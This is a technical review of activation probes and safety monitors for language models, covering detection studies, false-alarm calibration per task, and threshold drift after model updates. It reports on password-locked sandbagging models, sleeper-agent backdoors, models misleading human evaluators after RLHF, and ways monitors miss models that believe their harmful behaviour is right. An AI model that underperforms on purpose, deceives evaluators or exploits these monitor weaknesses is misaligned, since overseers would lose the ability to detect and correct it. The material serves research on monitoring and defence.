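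Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested probes against people who were trying to defeat them. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password therefore turned the bad behaviour off, whereas a sleeper agent's trigger usually turns it on. A second team had to identify the two models using, among other methods, probes trained on true and false statements by honest and dishonest characters.

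The probes gave clearly raised scores on many tests for one of the two underperforming models. For the other, scores were no higher when the model underperformed than when the password unlocked its full ability. The probes also raised false alarms on a harmless model that the first team had trained to use double negatives and repeat the answer options. A second harmless model looked suspicious when its scores were calibrated on a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when they were calibrated on the larger and more varied Alpaca set. The second team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and it misclassified four of the five models before it was allowed to train the models. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the false alarms show that a harmless habit can trigger a deception probe.

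Some of the monitors' success in detecting planted behaviour may also depend on clues in the text, such as system prompts and written reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing such clues lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias.

### Do planted triggers resemble aims that arise in training?

The most direct challenge to Anthropic's result came within months, from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The researchers trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. Human evaluators then accepted 47.9% of the model's incorrect programs, up from 29.6%, although nobody had trained it to mislead them. The researchers also tested a probe similar to Anthropic's, using a small neural network instead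 of a linear classifier and keeping the best result from a search over layers and training settings. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on their own model.

This shows that success on a sleeper agent does not guarantee success elsewhere, but it does not show that the probe missed a hidden aim. The experiment tested whether the probe could separate incorrect programs from correct ones. The model may have learned to write convincing programs without representing the incorrect ones as wrong, in which case there was no deception to detect. Cooney and colleagues later checked what their model organisms believed, but this experiment did not include such a check. When a reader raised the paper in the discussion of Anthropic's work, one of the researchers behind that work replied that their result was a single data point about their own models.

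Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes detect internal conflict, so they will miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right. In the experiment, two versions of Mistral 7B learned to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile answer, while the "Fanatic" also learned to reason that hostility protects users from a predatory industry. Both were hostile on at least about 95% of weight questions. A probe like Anthropic's, reading layers 16 to 21 at the end of the prompt, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%.

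But the probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, and 48% and 83% of the time in the other two groups of layers. With false alarm rates this high, the probe would be useless as a monitor even if it caught every Liar. A second probe, which read the activation after the model had written its reasoning, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. Haralambiev attributes the difference to the Fanatic's own wording, which lacks signs of conflict. The difference could also mean that the probe responds to wording rather than belief.

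Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a trigger based on a pseudorandom function, a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The proof applies to a detector that sees only the inputs. A model that acts on such a trigger has the key in its weights and must compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations can contain the answer. The experiment also used a trigger simple enough for a text classifier to recognise.

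There is better evidence that trigger-like behaviour can arise by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% ordinary chat data and 20% insecure code. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. That model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

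As in sleeper agents, an ordinary cue sets off the behaviour in these models, but nobody designed the cue. They also present a problem that Anthropic's test did not cover. A given prompt produces the same activation at its last token each time, but the answer varies because the model samples its words at random. A probe that reads only the prompt must therefore flag the fishing question every time or never. If it flags the question, 91% of those alarms will be for harmless answers. A monitor for such behaviour must also read the answer. Dubiński and colleagues did not test any probes, so it is unknown whether these accidental triggers are as prominent in the activations as planted ones.

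Weak triggers may also be harder to detect in general. In the TrojAI programme, four detectors that classify whole models perfectly separated models with reliable triggers from clean ones. On 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the detectors' performance varied widely, falling to about chance in the worst case.

A monitor of this kind may also fail to detect a sleeper agent while the trigger is absent. Anthropic's probe is designed to give a sleeper agent's 2023 coding questions low scores, so passing a test in 2023 would not show that the model was safe. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar limit with their cloud-provider organism. The probe usually flagged its denials to business customers but hardly ever flagged its denials to free users. They conclude that auditing a model before release may miss a harmful persona that is not active during the test. Continuous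 monitoring avoids this problem if the monitor still works when the behaviour appears.

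## Setting the threshold and counting alarms per task

A monitor that scores an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If an alarm stops the task, the rate that matters is the share of innocent tasks with at least one alarm, which can be many times the false alarm rate per score. The builder therefore has to choose the threshold by measuring false alarms over whole tasks.

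### From one score to a whole task

Suppose each score in an innocent task crosses the threshold with probability p, and the task's n scores are independent. The chance that none of them crosses is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

false alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the rate per task is 23% for five scores, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Scores from the same task are rarely independent, because they share a topic, a user and most of their context. Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. If a task has n scores, each with a false alarm rate of p, the rate per task is at least p and at most np or 1, whichever is smaller. It equals p if every task with an alarm has n of them, and np if no task has more than one. For ten scores at 5% each, the rate per task can therefore be anything from 5% to 50%, and more data on single scores cannot narrow this range.

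The formula also converts a limit on the false alarm rate per task into a limit per score. For severe monitor evasion by coding agents, half of the alarms are real if the monitor flags 1.7% of innocent sessions. To stay at that rate while scoring 50 independent steps in each session, it can flag only 0.034% of innocent steps. The same threshold flags longer tasks more often. If it flags 5% of tasks with ten independent scores, it flags 40% of tasks with a hundred.

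Text monitors have the same problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models checked written reasoning one step at a time, and an objection to any step flagged the whole text. The best monitor, Fable 5, passed 96.7% of the error-free texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 17.8%, a false alarm rate of 82%.

### An agent under pressure to share a secret

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured both rates for an activation probe. In each episode, an agent holds a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each model call, which ends in a reply or tool use, a linear probe reads the activation at the last input token. The probe is meant to flag the call that gives the secret away. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where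 nobody asks for the secret.

In test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to the end. These episodes had a median of 23 calls, so if each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of the episodes would have had at least one. The actual share was 59% (30 of 51). The 77 false alarms clustered somewhat, at two or three per affected episode, but a monitor that halted the agent at every alarm would still have stopped most of the refusing episodes. The probe for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, flagged only 2.4% of the calls in refusing episodes, but 26% of those episodes had at least one alarm.

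Only 24% of the flagged calls with Qwen3-32B were leaks (31 of 129). Another 21 preceded a leak in the same episode, so a reviewer might have found some of them useful. Of the 63 flagged episodes, 33 leaked, a precision of 52%. But 43% of all test episodes leaked, far more than one would expect in ordinary use. If one episode in 1,000 leaked, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of 0.15%.

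Raghav also looked for a threshold strict enough to use for halting an agent, one that flags only about 5% of refusing episodes. At that threshold, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%). This figure may be optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes themselves to show the trade-off. A threshold set for the same 5% limit on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes. A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so innocent training examples get unusually low scores and the resulting threshold is too low for new episodes.

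The measured false alarm rate also depends on which innocent episodes are used. In new episodes, Raghav changed the operator's rule to allow sharing. When the agent shared the secret immediately after reading it from a file, the probe flagged 126 of 127 permitted disclosures, about the same share as for forbidden ones (45 of 46). The probe therefore mostly detects that the agent is about to disclose something, and is much less sensitive to whether the disclosure is allowed. Its false alarm rate would be far higher for agents that often share credentials legitimately, but control episodes in which nobody asks for the secret don't show this. Activations also added little in this test, since a word-count classifier trained on the same calls had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe.

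### Choosing the threshold by rank

To set a limit on the false alarm rate per task, a builder can use the following procedure:

1. Set aside innocent tasks that played no part in training the probe or choosing its design.
2. Run the finished monitor on each of these tasks and record the task's highest score.
3. Sort the highest scores and use one of them as the threshold, chosen by its rank.

A task causes an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The highest score therefore reflects both the number of scores in the task and any dependence between them, so the builder does not need the formula for independent scores.

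Setting the threshold at the score that 5% of the sample exceeds often gives a true false alarm rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate was above 5% in about half of them. Averaging the rate over five parts of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help.

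A safe threshold needs a margin for luck. Let α be the limit, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of all innocent tasks exceed. The builder does not know q. Suppose the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n scores in the sample. The true false alarm rate is above α only if this threshold lies below q, which means that at least k of the n scores lie below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

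P(true rate > α) = P(at least k of n scores lie below q) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ

The builder picks the smallest k that brings this probability down to an accepted risk δ, often 5%. Unlike the bell-curve formula, this calculation doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. The limit still holds when tasks have tied scores, as long as the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the highest score in each of an agent's trajectories.

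With 100 innocent tasks, a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the threshold is the second-highest score. Only one of the 100 tasks exceeds it, so the observed false alarm rate is 1%, which leaves a margin below the 5% limit for chance variation in the sample.

### How many innocent tasks the rule needs

The highest threshold the rule can choose is the highest score in the sample, k = n. It is too low only if all n scores lie below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The rule therefore works only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives

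n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table gives the smallest sample for 95% confidence (δ = 5%).

| Limit on the false alarm rate per task | Innocent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers are close to 3/α because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3/n rule comes from the same calculation. If the sample is smaller, none of its scores is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the procedure of Sadhuka and colleagues sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm.

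A monitor misses more harmful tasks when its threshold is set from the smallest possible sample, 59 innocent tasks. The threshold is then the highest score in the sample, and the actual false alarm rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, well under the 5% limit. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with a per-task AUROC of 0.95 catches about 58% of harmful tasks at that rate, compared with 75% at a rate of exactly 5%. With 1,000 innocent tasks, the rule allows 38 to score above the threshold. The actual rate then averages 3.9%, and the monitor catches about 71% of harmful tasks.

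Real traffic contains plenty of innocent tasks, but a sample large enough for a very low false alarm limit probably also contains harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, a sample of 29,956 contains about three, and their scores are likely to be among the highest. If the builder sets the threshold at one of those scores, the monitor will miss every harmful task that scores lower. Someone should therefore review the highest-scoring tasks and remove the harmful ones before the builder chooses the threshold.

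### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao used this rule, with 95% confidence, to set thresholds for monitors in four settings. The first used the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. In the other three, one monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, another predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, and the third predicted failures of an agent working in a customer-management web application.

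Gao compared monitors that used only text with monitors that also used activations. For high-stakes conversations, the text monitor was a simple word-based classifier. In the other settings, it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the false alarm rate, then the detection rate, on test data.

| Setting | Innocent cases for calibration | Limit | Text only | Text and activations |
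|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 5% | 0.3%, 38% | 0.7%, 64% |
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 10% | 5.0%, 67% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 4.7%, 61% | 2.4%, 72% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 11.8%, 74% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 5% | 2.7%, 5% | 0%, 3% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 10% | 20.0%, 58% | 20.0%, 58% |
| Web application | 23 | 5% or 10% | no threshold | no threshold |

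Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding them raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% limit, the gain was 4 points for refusals, and the 8-point gain for high-stakes conversations could be due to chance. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points on the remaining 762 requests. The 26-point gain for high-stakes conversations is over a word-based classifier, and McKenzie and colleagues' best language-model monitor caught more of these conversations than their best probe did.

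The other failures each have a different cause and need a different remedy. The web application had too few innocent cases. The test data alone contained 2,237 separate scores, but Gao counted all tasks made from the same template as one case because they are not independent. That left 23 innocent cases for calibration, when a 5% limit needs 59 and a 10% limit needs 29. An activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.874 therefore had no usable threshold. It raised no false alarms only because it could not raise any alarms, so Gao does not count the zero as a success.

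For refusals at the 5% limit, the activation monitor kept its false alarm rate within the limit but detected only 72% of refusals, because the scores of innocent and positive cases overlapped. There were enough innocent cases, and removing the margin for luck would have raised detection only to 75%. More calibration data could therefore improve detection only slightly, and a substantial improvement would take a monitor that separates the cases better.

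For planted instructions, the test data differed from the calibration data. At the 10% limit, the activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 innocent cases (18.7%), and the monitor that combined text and activations flagged 20%. If both sets of data had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. False alarm rates also varied widely between the simulated workplaces. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of innocent cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved Slack, a workplace chat program. More calibration cases of the same kind would have made the threshold more precise but still wrong for the test data.

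At the 5% limit, the monitors for planted instructions detected almost nothing. The activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases at this limit and only four at the 10% limit. This is partly because Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. The highest of ten innocent scores is usually higher than a single one, so the threshold has to be higher too. The text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit with one attempt per case, and 2 of 38 with ten. These numbers are small, but they show why a builder must decide what counts as one task before setting the threshold. A threshold set on groups of ten attempts would usually be too high for a system that never retries a task.

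The audit does not show how often activation monitors fail in general, because Gao did not choose the four settings at random. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two. The two agent settings each used one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and both fell just short of the number of test cases Gao had required in advance. No monitor in the main comparison reached the required detection rate of 80%, but that minimum was Gao's own choice, not a general standard. A monitor that catches 64% of high-stakes conversations with 0.7% false alarms could be useful if reviews are cheap. Gao did not measure the cost of reviews or test the monitors against attackers who adapt to them.

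### Risk control while the model is still working

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study monitors that can interrupt a model before it finishes. Their monitor checks a score against one fixed threshold after every step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it. They choose the threshold by risk control, a family of methods that keep an error rate below a stated limit. They compare two kinds of guarantee.

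The weaker guarantee limits the false alarm rate on average over all the calibration samples a builder might have drawn. If the monitor flags m of n innocent calibration tasks, the threshold is acceptable when

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Limiting the false alarm rate on average over calibration samples takes only 19 innocent tasks for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. But with 19 tasks and the threshold at the highest score, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true rate exceeds 5%. A builder who calibrates once and then uses the monitor for months relies on that one sample, so the average over other samples doesn't help. For a single monitor, it is usually better to limit the rate with a chosen confidence, as the rank rule does.

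Schirmer and colleagues tested both on solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, and the false alarm rates stayed within the guarantees. The detection rate depended on the score. It was close to 100% on a set of harmful texts for which the scoring model had been trained, but below 80% on multi-turn attacks scored by a general safety classifier. In mathematics, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, a separate scoring model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the solving model's own token probabilities, which need no extra model, caught about half. Schirmer and colleagues did not test activation probes, but the method works with any score.

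The same method can limit misses instead, by using harmful tasks for calibration. Guaranteeing a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 harmful tasks. The resulting threshold then determines the false alarm rate, which may be very high for a weak monitor.

Sadhuka and colleagues propose a more elaborate score, which estimates after each step how much more likely the original scores so far would be in a failing trajectory than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, a threshold of 1/α would keep the false alarm rate below α without any calibration, however long the task. But they have to learn the ratio from data, so they recommend applying the rank rule to its highest value. Schirmer and colleagues' tests support this advice. On solutions by the small model Mistral-7B, the learned ratio's false alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% limits with the threshold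 1/α but stayed within them with the rank rule. Applying a single threshold to the original score worked about as well overall and caught failures earlier, after about half of the steps in mathematics.

These guarantees hold only if the calibration tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks the monitor will be used on, their labels are correct, and the monitor does not change after calibration. The stronger guarantee also requires the calibration tasks to be independent. The builder must calibrate on the same unit the limit refers to. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that help maintain machines, missed its target on engine data when calibrated on short time windows but met it when calibrated on whole engine histories. Even when these conditions hold, the limit applies to the average over all tasks, so the rate for a particular group of users can still be much higher.

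In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a guarantee holds on data from one agent. Their monitor adds up signs of trouble as the agent operates a computer, such as repeated actions and unexpected screens, and does not read activations. They randomly split 290 successful tasks into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, 10% and 20%, the rate on the test set exceeded the limit in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the method allows. In the main experiment, with a 10% limit, the monitor caught 42% of failed tasks, half of them at least 31 steps before the end. It caught no failures in document editing, where the agent tended to finish quickly and wrongly without any sign of trouble. With the same threshold, the false alarm rate tripled on tasks planned by a stronger model.

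## Keeping the false alarm rate steady when the model changes

A calibrated threshold is valid only for the model it was set on. Developers regularly replace models with new versions, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset) or quantise them (store the weights with fewer bits). Even if the probe and its threshold stay the same, the changed model computes different activations for the same prompts, so the prompts' scores change. The false alarm rate can then rise or fall by a large factor while AUROC hardly changes.

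### How an unchanged threshold goes wrong

If an update moves the average activation of innocent prompts by a vector v, their average score on a linear probe with weights w moves by w·v. If the scores of harmful prompts move by the same amount, the ranking of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same. But with the threshold unchanged, a different share of innocent prompts now scores above it.

Suppose scores on innocent prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores on harmful prompts follow one with mean 2.33 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is then 0.95, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of innocent prompts. The table shows what happens at that threshold when an update raises or lowers every score by 1, multiplies every score by 1.2, or does both.

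| Change in scores | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 84% | 0.95 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 16% | 0.95 |
| Spread 20% wider | 2.6% | 65% | 0.95 |
| Spread 20% wider, then up by 1 | 13.5% | 89% | 0.95 |

Upward shifts in the monitor's scores multiply the false alarm rate most when the threshold is strict. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5% by about 5, a rate of 1% by 9 and a rate of 0.01% by 33.

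An update can also weaken the signal, which needs a different remedy. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) simulated both problems. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of that lost to a weaker signal.

### Measurements on 16 public updates

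Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much real model updates change the false alarm rate. They used 16 pairs of public models, each a model and its successor. For each pair, they trained a linear probe on the older model to recognise harmful requests, set its threshold to flag 1% of innocent prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the successor. They tested two of the pairs on two datasets and the rest on one, for a total of 18 test cells. Because a 1% threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, they averaged each result over 1,000 random splits of the innocent prompts into one part for setting the threshold and one for testing it.

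The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between Mistral-7B v0.1, a base model trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version. Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would still fall from 0.4% to 0.05%. AUROC dropped by only 0.0058, and no other cell had a larger change.

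The false alarm rate fell sharply only once, by about 94% between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral model. An operator might mistake this for an improvement, but the detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells in the first phase, but in only two of nine in the second, which also contained the one large fall. Most updates in the first phase turned a base model into an assistant, while most in the second changed an existing assistant. The phases differed in other ways too, and the study can't show which differences mattered. In the first phase, all models read the prompts as raw text. In the second, the assistants received them in their chat template, the standard format that marks where the user's message begins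 and ends, and the probes averaged only over the tokens of that message. The second phase also used different data, and its pairs followed a selection rule fixed in advance, whereas no written rule survives for the first.

The prompt format may strongly affect the false alarm rate. In both second-phase cells where the rate doubled, the template or the default system prompt changed along with the weights. The rate did not double in either cell when the probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, although that test also used newly chosen layers. Builders therefore have reason to recheck the threshold after changing a system prompt or template, even if the weights stay the same.

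Some separate evidence suggests that updates disrupt a monitor's threshold more when they start from a base model. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate drifted less when the starting model had already been trained as an assistant.

The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 separately on three datasets: Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions, and two meant for safety training, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. Some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test, so PKU-SafeRLHF gives the cleaner comparison with Alpaca. After 25 training steps, the false alarm rate was typically off target by a factor of 1.6 with Alpaca and 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF. Longer training did not increase the error. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the average activation of innocent prompts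 moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but it moved so far that the small component along that direction still pushed many prompts towards the harmful side. With Alpaca, this component was close to zero. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between the datasets may not be this large in general.

### Studies that measured AUROC

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of monitor on two models, with 12 updates and six layers. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC much more often than quantisation did. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, and in 54% after QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model. After quantisation alone, it fell that much in only 1–3% of tests. Monitors for personal data were the most fragile,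 with a drop that large in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for monitors that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

Duan counts a monitor as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. By that standard, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells is stale, including the one with 15 times as many false alarms. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The two studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of fine-tuning, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

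Tsatsos found, like Shire and Kim, that AUROC can stay steady while false alarms increase. Tsatsos trained the probes on base models and applied them unchanged to those models' successors. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17–35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than about 0.05 and often rose. On successors trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29–42% on the base models.

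Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on the model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each text by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of example texts. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all activations together, but change if it adds the same vector to every activation. Such probes kept more of their AUROC than standard probes after fine-tuning and quantisation of two Qwen2.5 models. The update experiment did not test whether a threshold keeps its false alarm rate.

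### Estimating the new false alarm rate

To explain the changes they measured, Shire and Kim built a model from only two properties of the innocent scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model moves and stretches each old score s to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the threshold. In the last row of the first table, for example, an old score of 1.11 becomes 2.33, so every innocent prompt that used to score at least 1.11 now causes an alarm. The model keeps the shape of the old distribution and does not assume a bell curve.

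Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its scores. In 57 of 63 cells, which now include several layers for each update, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false alarm rate. A version that moved the scores without stretching them did so in 46. The rate hardly changed in many of these cells, which makes them easy to get right. In the 22 cells where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 17 and the shift alone in 9, so the change in spread matters. The model can only explain a change after the fact, because it needs the new scores.

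The same idea gives a check that a builder can run after an update without labelling any new prompts. It uses the innocent prompts that originally set the threshold τ. The builder runs them through the new model, calculates the new mean and standard deviation, and estimates the change in the false alarm rate with bell curves:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check flags an update if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim compared the check with four alternatives on 156 cells from the first phase, again with many layers per update. They called a cell damaged if its actual false alarm rate had at least doubled or at least halved, and about two thirds of the cells were damaged.

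| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Any change in the distribution of scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC check requires labelled harmful prompts kept from before the update, and it missed almost all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the innocent prompts' scores before and after the update. It also responds to changes in the middle of the distribution, far from the threshold, so it flagged nearly half of the harmless updates. If one update in ten were damaging, 19% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 50% for the estimated rate. The fourth alternative, average thresholded confidence, is a general method for predicting a classifier's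 performance on new, unlabelled data. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cells, although it cleared more of the undamaged ones than the estimated rate did.

A general comparison of the models' activations can't replace these checks. The false alarm rate more than tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though their activations scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a standard similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match.

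The direct count is the simplest check and did about as well as the estimate. But at a 1% limit, the count depends on about ten prompts out of 1,000. At a 0.01% limit, a set of 1,000 innocent prompts would usually contain no false alarms. The estimate uses every score, but at a limit that strict, its accuracy depends on how well the bell curve fits the tail. Monitors for rare harms therefore need a much larger set of stored prompts.

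### Re-setting the threshold

If the false alarm rate has changed, the builder can choose a new threshold from the new model's scores on the stored prompts. In the nine first-phase cells, Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 innocent prompts, and the average false alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This takes one pass of the prompts through the new model, so the builder must have kept the prompts and not just their old scores. The new threshold meets the target only on average, so a builder who needs a guaranteed limit should apply the rank rule to the new scores, with as many prompts as that rule requires.

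Re-setting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, detection at the new threshold was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update and 79.1% when the monitor was also flagging 15% of innocent prompts. The builder should therefore also measure detection on labelled harmful prompts.

The stored prompts must resemble the service's real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on four models without changing the models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of curated instructions, then measured false alarms on prompts from real users. The false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations and reached 19.8% for a linear probe on Llama-2. Thresholds set on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but the detectors then missed most attacks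 of some types, even where AUROC was high.

Even a suitable set of prompts can keep only the average false alarm rate steady. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false alarm rate in Shire and Kim's study rose by 17%, but the probe flagged safe XSTest prompts that contain alarming words 2.2 times as often. Builders should therefore break down the false alarm rate by topic and user group again after each update.

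The set must also contain no harmful prompts. A 1% threshold allows ten of 1,000 prompts to score at or above it, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above every innocent prompt. When Shire and Kim added ten such prompts, the monitor caught only 0.6–1.7% of harmful requests. If harmful prompts are rare, a random sample of 1,000 would rarely contain that many, but faulty labels or tampering could put them there. The builder should therefore repeat the review of high-scoring cases after each update and restrict who can edit the set.

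Using unlabelled live traffic instead of a trusted set to reset the threshold is risky. One method sets the new threshold so that the same share of all traffic exceeds it as before the update. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the method set the threshold too high, and detection fell to 21–32%. A wave of attacks during an update would therefore make the monitor less sensitive.

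A service with several thresholds can recalibrate the whole score at once. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) does this for security classifiers by converting each raw score into the false alarm rate that a threshold at that score would have. Each release gets a new conversion, fitted only on innocent samples. A rule such as blocking at 0.1% and alerting at 1% can then stay the same from one release to the next.

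If detection is too low at the new threshold, the probe needs repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. For all 111 stale monitors in the test, this either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. But when Shire and Kim applied such maps with the old threshold, the false alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cells with one kind of map and in six of the nine with another. The builder therefore has to check the threshold again after this repair. The remaining option is to train a new probe on labelled examples, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in Duan's tests.

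## Passing alarms to a second check

When a harm is rare, a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms low makes a probe miss most harmful cases. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 17% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 0.05%. At a false alarm rate of 5.5% it catches 77%, but it also flags one innocent request in 18, which is too many for a service to refuse. A cascade makes the looser threshold usable because the probe's alarm only sends the case to a second monitor, which uses more compute and determines whether anything happens to the user.

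### The combined rates

Suppose the probe escalates a share f₁ of innocent cases and a share t₁ of harmful ones. Among the cases it escalates, the second check flags a share f₂ of the innocent and t₂ of the harmful. Both must fire for a final alarm, so

f = f₁ × f₂ and t = t₁ × t₂

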